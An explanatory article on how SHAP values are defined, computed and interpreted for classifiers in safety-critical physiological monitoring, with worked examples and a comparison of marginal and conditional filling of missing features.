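# SHAP explanations of classifiers in safety-critical physiological monitoring, and how far they can be trusted

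## Physiological monitors, their classifiers and what an explanation of an alarm is

A physiological monitor continuously measures signs such as heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Traditional monitors sound an alarm when one reading crosses a fixed limit. Researchers now add classifiers, programs that learn from past records to combine many readings into one probability, such as the chance that a patient's oxygen will drop within the next minute. Most of these classifiers are too large for anyone to understand by reading them. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the most common method for explaining their output, splits the output for one case into a contribution from each input. An alarm can then come with a list showing how much each input, such as the oxygen reading, the breathing rate or the patient's age, contributed. How far that list can be trusted depends on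 what the classifier does, what its inputs are, and what the reader hopes to learn from it.

### Three monitors

During general anaesthesia a clip on the finger estimates oxygen saturation (SpO2), the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Children have small oxygen reserves, and their saturation can fall within a minute. *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers trained on 800 children's operations at one Korean hospital and tested on 134 at another. Each classifier uses one minute of data to estimate whether saturation will drop below 95% in the next minute. The best model at the first hospital had an AUROC of 0.855 there, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen minute that preceded a drop above a randomly chosen minute that didn't 85.5% of the time. Its AUROC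 at the second hospital was 0.786. Because only about 1% of the one-minute stretches precede a drop, even a model that ranks them well produces many false alarms, as Baek, Park and colleagues acknowledge. They also used SHAP to show which signals moved the predictions, much as an earlier system called Prescience listed contributing factors beside its running estimate of risk.

In intensive care, the danger builds over hours. A common example is sepsis, in which the body's disordered response to an infection damages its own organs. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (Karim, Kim and Jeong, 2026) used the first 24 hours of vital signs from 51,598 adults in MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital, to predict who would die later in the same hospital stay. About one in ten died. A predicted probability triggers an alarm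 only if it reaches a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the best model flagged 9% of the patients who died. At 0.1 it flagged 73% of them, but roughly three out of four flags were false. SHAP explains the probability, but its attributions don't cover the threshold, which someone chooses separately.

The third setting is the car. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which sets rules for drowsiness warnings in new vehicles, fatigue plays a part in 10 to 25% of the Union's road crashes. A system must warn the driver at or before level 8 of the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". Under the regulation, systems infer drowsiness mainly from steering and lane position and may use physiological measurements only as a supplement. In 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a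 regulation based on the European one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026). Heart-based detection is therefore still mostly limited to research, though the sensors are getting less obtrusive. In *Early Drowsiness Detection via Second-Order Derivative Analysis of Heart Rate Variability*, Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) recorded drivers' heart activity through electrodes in the seat back.

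*Predicting driver fatigue using HRV measures and machine learning* (Puspasari, Rus and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the usual design. Forty young drivers wearing chest straps each drove four half-hour simulator sessions after a normal night's sleep and four after a short one. For the model the study later explained, "fatigued" meant the third or fourth session and "not fatigued" meant the first or second. The classifier therefore learned to tell late driving from early driving, as a stand-in for fatigue.

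### From a signal to a table

Logistic regression and tree models take a table as input. Each row is a stretch of time, called a window, and each column is a feature, one number computed from that window.

The simplest way to fill the table is to copy the readings in. Baek and colleagues recorded six signals every two seconds: saturation, the oxygen fraction in the supplied gas, exhaled carbon dioxide, and three ventilator measurements (peak pressure, volume per breath and volume per minute). One minute gives 30 readings of each signal, or 180 numbers, and age, sex, height and weight bring the row to 184. Karim and colleagues instead summarised each of six vital signs by its mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, first value and last value over the day. To these 36 columns they added age, the square of age, sex, and the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure). Other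 studies add slopes. For example, Shahriar (2025), in *Why Nonlinear Models Matter*, cut wristband recordings into 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds and recorded, among other features, the slope of the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating.

Heart signals need one more step, which is to measure the RR intervals. An electrocardiogram shows a sharp peak, the R wave, at every beat, and an RR interval is the time from one peak to the next. These intervals vary even at rest, and the variation changes with stress and sleepiness. Heart-rate variability features measure this variation. SDNN is the standard deviation of the intervals in a window. RMSSD is the root mean square of the differences between neighbouring intervals, so it reflects quick beat-to-beat changes much more than slow drift. Frequency measures divide the variation into slow and fast bands.

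Many columns in such a table measure nearly the same thing. Mean arterial pressure lies between the systolic and diastolic pressures and moves with both. The square of age adds no information to age. *Exploring the Relationships Between Physiological Signals During Automated Fatigue Detection* (Kakhi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2025) describes each 20-second window by 117 relations between pairs of signals. These include both covariance and correlation, although a correlation is the covariance divided by the two signals' standard deviations.

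The rows overlap too. In *Tracking Vigilance While Driving*, Duverger, Moser and colleagues (2026) cut each 30-minute drive into 51 five-minute windows starting 30 seconds apart, so neighbouring rows share 90% of their data. A random forest given all 27 heart-rate-variability features computed for each window separated rested from sleep-deprived driving with 85% accuracy. One given only the time-domain features (those computed directly from the intervals between heartbeats) reached 90%. With twelve participants, the gap may be partly luck, but the other features clearly added little.

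In the study by Puspasari and colleagues, two of the eight features should be duplicates. Mean heart rate in beats per minute is 60,000 divided by the mean RR interval in milliseconds, apart from a small averaging error. SHAP ranked these two features first and second. In the published averages for well-rested drivers, the RR interval falls over the four sessions from 781 to 661 milliseconds, and the heart rate also falls, from 90 to 76. Both cannot fall together, because shorter intervals between beats mean a faster heart rate. The four RR averages convert to about 77, 82, 84 and 91 beats per minute, which is nearly the printed heart-rate row (90, 84, 82, 76) in reverse order. Both features also correlate negatively with the drivers' own fatigue ratings, so the reversal is probably in the data and not just a misprint. If so, the classifier was trained on heart rates that contradict the RR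 intervals.

Duplicated columns matter for explanations because a classifier can draw the same information from either copy, and any explanation method has to divide the credit between them somehow. In Karim and colleagues' ranking, the mean breathing rate comes first and the first recorded breathing rate third. How important breathing looks depends partly on how many columns the analyst used to represent it.

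The name of a column can also mislead. The methods section of the study by Baek and colleagues describes rescaling every signal to run from 0 to 1 within its own minute. This would remove the absolute level, so a child with oxygen saturation steady at 99% would look the same as one steady at 96%. But the results section treats normalisation as a variant that made the predictions worse, and the discussion concludes that the model relies mainly on absolute values just before the event. A SHAP value labelled "SpO2" could therefore refer to either the rescaled signal or the absolute saturation.

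### The classifiers and the scale they add on

Several of these models add up evidence. Probabilities are awkward to add because they have to stay between 0 and 1, so the models usually add log-odds instead. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, about −2.2 when p is 0.1, and about +2.2 when p is 0.9. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.72 whatever the starting probability, but the change in probability varies. It raises 0.10 to 0.23, 0.50 to 0.73, and 0.90 to 0.96.

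Logistic regression is the plainest model on this scale. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant:

log(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

If the weight for breathing rate is 0.1, ten extra breaths a minute add 1 to the log-odds, whatever the patient's other readings are.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features, such as whether saturation is below 96% and, if so, whether exhaled carbon dioxide is below 30. Each path ends in a leaf, whose prediction is computed from the training cases that reached it. Because later tests depend on earlier results, a tree can treat the same carbon dioxide reading differently at different saturations. Logistic regression can't do that unless someone adds a column for the combination.

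A random forest trains many decision trees and averages their predictions. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the training cases and chooses each split from a random subset of the features. A single tree changes a lot when the data change a little, and averaging makes the predictions more stable.

Gradient boosting grows small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors that remain after the previous ones. The model adds up the outputs of all the trees, usually in log-odds, and converts the total into a probability. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used implementations. Forests and boosted models are both called tree ensembles.

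*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026) distinguishes transparent models, such as logistic regression and single trees, from models that need an explanation added afterwards. The boosted model of Baek and colleagues needs an added explanation, as it has 2,000 trees, each up to five splits deep, and so up to 64,000 leaves. The improvement from using a more complex model varies. Karim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.803 for XGBoost against 0.728 for logistic regression, a solid gain. For distinguishing late from early driving, Puspasari and colleagues found 0.785 against 0.751, with overlapping confidence intervals. A reader might reasonably prefer the model that needs no separate explanation in that case.

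### Explaining one alarm and explaining a model

An attribution is a number that measures an input feature's share of one model output. A SHAP value is an attribution computed using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. For each case, the SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, which is the model's average output. Positive values raise the prediction relative to the baseline, and negative values lower it.

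A local explanation is the set of attributions for one output. A global explanation summarises many local ones, usually by averaging the absolute SHAP values of each feature over all patients. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* (2025) reports both. The ratio of C-reactive protein to albumin had the largest average over the whole group, 0.32. C-reactive protein rises with inflammation, while albumin, a blood protein, tends to fall in severe illness. For one patient with a predicted mortality of 0.84, the same ratio contributed +0.31.

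A feature's global score need not match its importance to a single alarm. Suppose body temperature adds 2 to the log-odds for one patient in fifty and nothing for the rest. Its global score is then 0.04, near the bottom of most rankings, although it may be the whole reason for that one patient's alarm. Averaging absolute values also discards the sign, so a ranking does not show whether a feature raises or lowers risk.

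Most published explanations are global. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies that predict death or other outcomes in adults with sepsis. Boosting was the main method in 44 and a random forest or similar tree ensemble in 12. Sixty-four studies offered some explanation of their model, most often with SHAP. The explanation was usually a ranking of features over the whole cohort, and few studies connected it to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or anything a clinician did. Only three of the 75 evaluated their model prospectively. SHAP is thus much more common in papers about sepsis models than in what a nurse or doctor reads when an alarm sounds.

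### Four questions inside "can I trust it?"

*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk models in heart surgery, cautions that such explanations approximate the model, do not describe causes, and can be unstable. These problems are separate, and evidence about one settles little about the others. Each could apply to an alarm from a monitor like that of Baek and colleagues, with SpO2 at the top of its SHAP list.

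One can ask whether a SHAP value matches its definition. Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation, so some programs estimate them from samples. The definition also leaves open what it means for the model not to have a reading, and programs handle this differently. Two correct programs can therefore give different values for the same alarm. Checking a value against its definition is a matter of mathematics and software, and can't be done with patient data.

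An explanation should also be stable, meaning that it stays the same when something changes that should not matter, such as the random seed, the set of reference patients, or a retraining of the model on a similar group. In this monitor, a new window begins every two seconds and shares almost all its readings with the last one. If SpO2 led the list in one window and ventilator pressure led it in the next, with the risk unchanged, the anaesthetist would have good reason to ignore both explanations.

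A perfectly repeatable list can still misdescribe the model. An attribution is faithful if it matches the model's reliance on a feature, meaning how the output depends on that feature. The obvious way to check this is to alter the saturation readings and see how the output changes. Duplicated features make this check harder. Changing a driver's heart rate without changing the RR interval produces an impossible combination of values, and the model's response to it may reveal little about its behaviour on real drivers.

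Finally, the person who receives the alarm wants to learn something true and useful about the patient or the driver. The fatigue study shows how an explanation could meet the other three requirements and still fail this one. Suppose its SHAP values were computed exactly, came out the same on every run and matched the classifier's behaviour in every test. If the heart-rate column really is inverted, a driver would still read that a slowing heart indicated fatigue when the heart had sped up. An accurate explanation may also add nothing useful. An anaesthetist who reads that low saturation contributed most to a warning of low saturation could have learned as much from the oximeter.

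## The Shapley value of a prediction, worked out on a linear classifier

When the Shapley value is applied to a classifier, the players are the features of one case, and the joint result to be divided among them is the difference between the model's output and the baseline.

### Averaging over orders

Suppose someone learns a patient's measurements one at a time. Before the first, the best guess at the model's output is the baseline. Each measurement then changes the guess, and after the last one the guess equals the actual output. The size of each change usually depends on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value averages the change a feature makes over all the orders in which the features could become known. This average is the feature's SHAP value.

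In symbols, let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the model's output with only the features in S known. The function v is the value function. It equals the baseline when S is empty, and the model's output for the case when S is N. For a given order, let P be the features that come before feature i. Then

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all n! orders.

Many orders put the same features before i, and grouping them gives the form that most papers print:

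φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out i.

|S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. With three features, i comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third, and last in a third. When i comes second, each of the other two features comes first half the time.

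*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, gives the example of a sickness score that is 0 for a patient with no symptoms, 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, and 2 for a patient with both. If an unknown symptom is treated as absent, then for a patient with both, whichever symptom becomes known first raises the score by 5, and the other lowers it by 3. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of (5 − 3)/2 = +1, and the two values add up to the score of 2. But neither symptom changes the score by 1 in either order, and the values don't show that a patient with only one symptom would score 5.

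### Four axioms and one solution

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published this rule in 1953. He justified it by listing properties that a fair division should have and proving that only one rule has them all. Modern accounts usually list four:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the output minus the baseline.
- Symmetry: if two features add the same amount to every set that contains neither, they get equal values.
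- Dummy: a feature that never changes v, whatever else is known, gets zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values under the two.

(Shapley's own list, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* reproduces, has three axioms because one of them covers both efficiency and dummy.)

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sketch the proof that only one solution satisfies these axioms. It starts with simple games in which a group of features yields a fixed amount if all its members are known, and nothing otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to every feature outside the group, and symmetry and efficiency require the amount to be split equally among the features inside it. Any value function, once the baseline is subtracted, can be written as a sum of such games in exactly one way, so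 additivity determines its attributions. The sickness score is the sum of three such games: 5 for fever, 5 for cough, and −8 for having both. Fever gets all of the first and half of the last, or 5 − 4 = 1, as before.

The proof needs every axiom. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that other rules become possible if symmetry, dummy or additivity is dropped. Crediting features in one fixed order breaks only symmetry. Dividing the total equally among all features breaks only the dummy axiom, and dividing it equally among those that have any effect breaks only additivity. The first two rules look plainly unfair. The third is crude, but it is harder to say why it is unfair, and additivity has the weakest claim of the axioms to be about fairness. Additivity is useful in practice for tree ensembles,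 because the SHAP values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' own SHAP values.

A more important limit on the theorem is that it does not supply the value function. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) state in *Shapley Values* that, for a given value function, exactly one solution satisfies the axioms. A different value function gives a different unique solution. The sickness example counted unknown symptoms as absent. Suppose they are instead filled in from a population in which half the people have a fever and, independently, half have a cough. The baseline is then the average score, 3. Learning of one symptom raises the expected score to 3.5, and learning of the second lowers it to 2, so each symptom gets (0.5 − 1.5)/2 = −0.5. The model and the patient are the same and both calculations satisfy all four axioms, but the symptoms now lower the score instead of raising it.

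Shapley values also depend on which model output is explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives separate Shapley values for a model's log-odds, its probability and its yes-or-no decision. The claim that SHAP is the only fair attribution therefore holds only after someone has chosen which output to explain and how to handle missing features.

### From games to predictions

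In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967), Shapley described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" and calculated it for simple economic models of ownership, production and exchange. Statisticians later used it to divide the explanatory power of a linear regression among its predictors. The resulting shares describe the model as a whole but not its prediction for any one case.

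Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the Shapley value to single predictions. Existing general-purpose methods masked one feature at a time and recorded how the output changed. This approach fails when features are redundant. If an alarm sounds when saturation is low or breathing is fast, and a patient has both, masking either feature alone leaves the alarm on. Both features therefore score zero, although together they are the whole reason for the alarm. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrated the problem with the logical expression "1 or 1". If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4 with neither input known and 1 once either is known to be 1. Whichever input comes first adds 1/4 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/8. Such redundancy is common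 in physiological monitoring data, where many columns overlap.

They measured what each group of features contributed beyond its smaller subgroups and divided that amount equally among the group's members. They had not started from Shapley's axioms, but they then proved that the result is the Shapley value. One of their test cases was a random forest that predicted whether breast cancer would return. They write that oncologists found the explanations very useful, though they did not measure how useful they were.

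Lundberg and Lee put this work and several rival methods into one framework. They observed that six existing methods, including the popular LIME, all explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature. They showed that among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy corresponds to efficiency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, the feature's attribution does not fall. With its usual settings, LIME does not produce Shapley values, so it violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

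Lundberg and Lee also asked 30 people recruited online to divide the credit for the sickness score between fever and cough. The most common answer agreed better with SHAP than with the two rival methods. This is some evidence that the rule matches how people divide credit in a two-symptom puzzle, but that puzzle is much simpler than a monitor with 184 columns.

### The formula for a linear model

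For a linear model the average over orders reduces to one multiplication. Write the log-odds from logistic regression as

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ.

Marginal SHAP fills in unknown features from background data, regardless of the known ones. Averaging a linear function over the background cases gives the same result as putting each unknown feature at its mean, so

v(S) = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ (features in S) + Σ βⱼ × mean of xⱼ (features outside S).

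When feature i becomes known, only its own term changes, from βᵢ times its mean to βᵢxᵢ. The added contribution is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = βᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ).

S does not appear on the right-hand side. The feature adds the same amount whenever it becomes known, and the average of identical numbers is that number:

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ).

The SHAP library's documentation gives the same formula for its linear explainer. The derivation doesn't require the features to be independent, because marginal SHAP ignores their correlations. For conditional SHAP, which fills in unknown values to fit the known ones, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the formula only when the features are independent.

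Lundberg and Lee give the same contributions but use the model's constant term, β₀, as the baseline. The baseline and contributions then add up to the model's output only if the terms βⱼ × mean of xⱼ sum to zero, as they do when every feature has been shifted to have mean zero. In general, the baseline is the mean output, β₀ + Σ βⱼ × mean of xⱼ.

### One alarm

A made-up classifier warns of deterioration from three readings. Its log-odds are −4 when every reading is at its average, which is a risk of about 1.8%. The coefficients are −0.5 per percentage point of oxygen saturation, +0.1 per breath a minute and +0.02 per heartbeat a minute. A patient has a saturation of 92%, 26 breaths a minute and a heart rate of 110.

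| Feature | Coefficient | Average | Patient | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation (%) | −0.5 | 97 | 92 | −5 | +2.5 |
| Breaths per minute | +0.1 | 16 | 26 | +10 | +1.0 |
| Heartbeats per minute | +0.02 | 80 | 110 | +30 | +0.6 |

The contributions add up to 4.1, raising the log-odds from −4 to 0.1 and the risk from about 1.8% to 52%. Saturation accounts for 2.5 of the 4.1, or 61%.

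Revealing the readings in the order of the table moves the log-odds from −4 to −1.5, −0.5 and 0.1. In the reverse order they go to −3.4, −2.4 and 0.1. Saturation adds 2.5 in both orders. On the probability scale it adds 16 percentage points when it comes first and 44 when it comes last, so explaining the probability would require averaging over orders even for this linear model.

The example also shows why the constant term makes a poor baseline. β₀ must be 41.3 for the log-odds to be −4 at the averages, and 41.3 is the output for a patient with no oxygen in the blood, no breathing and no heartbeat. This number has no medical meaning, because the linear model's predicted risk keeps falling as heart and breathing rates fall, even to zero.

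### What the contributions add to the coefficients

A coefficient depends on the unit of measurement. If the hospital recorded saturation as a fraction instead of a percentage, the coefficient would change from −0.5 to −50 and the model would make the same predictions. The patient's difference from the average would shrink from −5 to −0.05, so the contribution would still be +2.5. All three contributions are in log-odds, so a reader can compare them directly. Comparing the coefficients, such as −0.5 per point of saturation and +0.02 per heartbeat, is much less informative.

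Unlike coefficients, contributions also vary from patient to patient. A second patient has a saturation of 97%, 36 breaths a minute and a heart rate of 150. Breathing contributes +2.0 and heart rate +1.4, for a risk of about 35%. Saturation has the largest coefficient in the model but contributes nothing, because this patient's saturation equals the average. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) uses an older term for such a contribution, "situational importance", which means the difference between what a value contributes and the feature's expected contribution.

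The model still uses the second patient's saturation, even though it contributes zero to this prediction. If the saturation fell to 92% and nothing else changed, the predicted risk would rise from 35% to 87%. A feature with a coefficient of zero also contributes zero, but it does so for every patient and at every reading. One explanation isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. An anaesthetist who wants to know what to watch next would learn more from the coefficient.

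A measurement at its average can still make a nonzero contribution if it fills several columns. Karim and colleagues' table, for example, includes both age and the square of age. Suppose the patients' mean age is 60, with a standard deviation of 15. The mean of the squared ages is then 60² + 15² = 3,825, while a 60-year-old's squared age is 3,600. In a logistic regression on these columns, the age column would contribute nothing for that patient, and the squared column would contribute −225 times its coefficient. The total contribution of age is the sum of the two.

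For a linear model, a feature's global score is the absolute value of its coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean.

Anyone with the coefficients and the averages can calculate these values by hand, using subtraction and multiplication and no game theory. Štrumbelj and Kononenko note that nomograms, charts for adding up a prediction feature by feature, already used the same idea for logistic regression. The Shapley value extends it to models whose features interact. For logistic regression, SHAP is therefore a convenient way to display information already available from the model. Any error in the coefficients carries over to the SHAP values, and that error can be large when features are strongly correlated.

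### Estimating the values by sampling

For other models, the sum over sets of features soon becomes impossible to compute directly. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, from eight for three features to more than 10⁵⁵ for the 184 columns in the study by Baek and colleagues.

In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed estimating Shapley values by sampling. To estimate one feature's Shapley value, their algorithm picks a random order of the features and a random reference case. It then builds two artificial patients who have the real patient's values for every feature earlier in the order and the reference case's values for every later one. The feature being estimated takes the real value in one patient and the reference value in the other. The difference between the model's two outputs is one sample, and the estimate is the average of many. For a probability, about 65,000 samples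 per feature are enough in the worst case to put 99% of estimates within 0.01 of the true value. In their tests, about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably small error. With 184 features, that is still 184,000 pairs of artificial patients to explain one alarm.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the SHAP values of all the features together. It draws a set of features to treat as known, keeps the patient's values for them, and fills in the others from the background data. It then averages the model's outputs to get v for that set. After doing this for many sets, it fits a linear regression that predicts v from a row of ones and zeros marking which features were known. The regression coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

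This works because of the weights in the regression. A set S gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression on all possible sets returns the exact Shapley values. With ten features, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1 and a set of five about 0.0014. Very small and very large sets count most because they come closest to showing what a feature does alone or as the last to arrive. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which means in practice that the regression must match the baseline and the actual output exactly.

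In the three-reading alarm, v is −4 with no readings known; −1.5, −3 and −3.4 with one; −0.5, −0.9 and −2.4 with two; and 0.1 with all three. Adding contributions of 2.5, 1.0 and 0.6 for the known readings to the starting value of −4 gives all eight values exactly. Mayer and Wüthrich show that for any additive value function like this one, Kernel SHAP is exact once the sampled sets are varied enough to determine every coefficient.

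When features interact, sampling leaves an error. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explained the same census-income prediction 250 times and found that nearly all the error was random rather than systematic. The variance appeared to be inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many. They also found that the estimates converge faster if each sampled set of features is paired with the set of features it left out. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved that this pairing makes the estimates exact if no interaction involves more than two features.

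Kernel SHAP's regression has to match the baseline and the output, so its values add up correctly however few sets it samples. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual values are accurate.

Newer methods replace the linear regression with a richer model whose Shapley values are still easy to compute. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes this approach as typical of the most effective estimators. *PolySHAP* (2026), for example, adds terms for interactions between features and gets more accurate estimates than Kernel SHAP. With enough samples, both methods give the same Shapley values for a given value function, so more sampling cannot correct a value function that fills in missing measurements poorly.

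## What it means to leave a measurement out

Most classifiers can't run with an empty column, so a program that calculates SHAP values has to replace the readings it treats as unknown. Marginal and conditional SHAP replace them differently. Sarpong and Commey say the choice of value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

### Two rules for filling the gap

Let x stand for the patient's readings and X for those of a randomly chosen background patient. S is the set of known features, and R is the set of remaining ones. The two value functions are:

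Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

E means an average over background patients. The marginal rule keeps the patient's values for S and combines them with every background patient's values for R. The vertical bar in the conditional rule limits the average to background patients whose values for S match the patient's. This limit makes no difference if the features are independent, but otherwise the two rules generally give different results.

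Suppose x₁ is the heart rate from an electrocardiogram and x₂ is the pulse rate from a finger clip. Both are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. The model outputs x₁ and does not use x₂. One patient has a value of 2 for both.

| Known | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
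| x₂ only | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The rules differ only in the third row. Marginal filling averages x₁ over all patients, which gives 0. Conditional filling averages it over patients whose x₂ is 2, which gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Under the marginal rule, x₁ adds 2 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the SHAP values are 2 and 0. Under the conditional rule, x₁ adds 2 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, an average of 1.1. x₂ adds 1.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 0.9. The SHAP values sum to 2 under both rules, but conditional SHAP gives 45% of the credit to x₂, a reading the model never uses.

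Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule. Because conditional averages are hard to estimate, Kernel SHAP approximates them with marginal ones. Critics of this mismatch disagree about whether to correct the definition or improve the approximation.

### The case for marginal filling

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right all along. They start from the premise that an explanation of an output is about the algorithm, and that the algorithm's inputs cause its output. What causes the readings inside the patient's body is a separate matter. One can also change an input without changing the patient, by typing in a different number. To measure an input's effect, one should therefore set it by hand and leave the others alone. Typing 2 into the x₂ column does nothing to x₁, which keeps its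 usual spread. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value set by intervention,

E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The intervention breaks the link between known and unknown features but keeps the links among the unknown ones, because the program copies all the unknown values from the same background patient.

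Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, reach a similar position from the axioms. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes v. Most readers assume that this covers any feature that never changes the model's output, but under conditional filling such a feature can still change v, as x₂ does. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The fitting method gave seven of the measurements a coefficient of zero, yet conditional SHAP credited all seven. An auditor using conditional SHAP to check that a model ignores a patient's sex could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

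They also found a practical problem with the obvious way to estimate a conditional average, which is to use the patients in the data who match exactly. When readings are finely measured, no other patient matches. Whichever feature comes first is then enough to identify the patient and gets credit for the whole difference from the baseline, so averaging over orders gives every feature the same share. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Accepting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be. This is a serious objection to a crude estimator, but better estimators of the conditional rule can avoid it.

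### The case for conditional filling

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* instead argues that v(S) should be the best guess at the model's output given the known readings. The guess that minimises squared error is the conditional average. If the finger clip is known to show 2, guessing 0 for the model's output ignores that information, and a guess of 1.8 will usually be much closer.

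Both camps ran experiments that partly assume their conclusions. In simulations with ten correlated, skewed features and an XGBoost model, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* reports an average error of 1.182 for Kernel SHAP and 0.199 for the best new estimator, but the "true" values were conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues found marginal SHAP more accurate on linear models, but their correct answer was βᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), which is the marginal formula. These tests show how accurately each program computes the quantity its developers chose, but can't show whether the conditional or the marginal quantity is the better choice.

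The choice between conditional and marginal filling can reverse an explanation. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* also examined a model of mortgage default with 28 features in 12 groups. For one customer, the feature group that raised the predicted risk most under conditional filling lowered it most under marginal filling.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, that two models should get the same explanation if they give the same output for every case that can occur, since they behave identically in use. Conditional filling guarantees this because it evaluates the model only on cases that can occur, but marginal filling can explain the two models differently. For example, one version of a fatigue classifier could read heart rate directly and another could calculate it from the RR interval. Both would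 give the same output for every driver, but marginal SHAP would credit a different column in each.

Marginal SHAP values can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict income, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. Its marginal SHAP value for sex was zero, while its conditional values stayed close to the original network's. Janzing and colleagues could reply that zero is correct, since the new network no longer responds to that input. They disagree about whether inferring a person's sex from other features counts as using it.

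Frye and colleagues' most persuasive experiment tests both formulas against a correct answer that depends on neither. They simulated cases with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden on-off state. In 1% of cases, the first five features showed the opposite state from the rest. A detector learned to flag these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give its five largest values to those five features. Marginal SHAP failed in a quarter of cases when the noise was low and in two-thirds when it was high. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. Marginal filling mixes values from different cases, which breaks the correlations and creates new outliers for the detector to flag. Marginal SHAP explanations of a monitor that looks for disagreement between its sensors would be vulnerable to the same problem.

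### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose that marginal and conditional SHAP are right for different purposes, because marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". They used survey records of 25,535 people to fit a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index zero credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with the inputs, probably waist size most of all.

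To illustrate the first purpose, Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's top-ranked features to their averages in a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was inevitable because resetting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the output by exactly that feature's marginal SHAP value.

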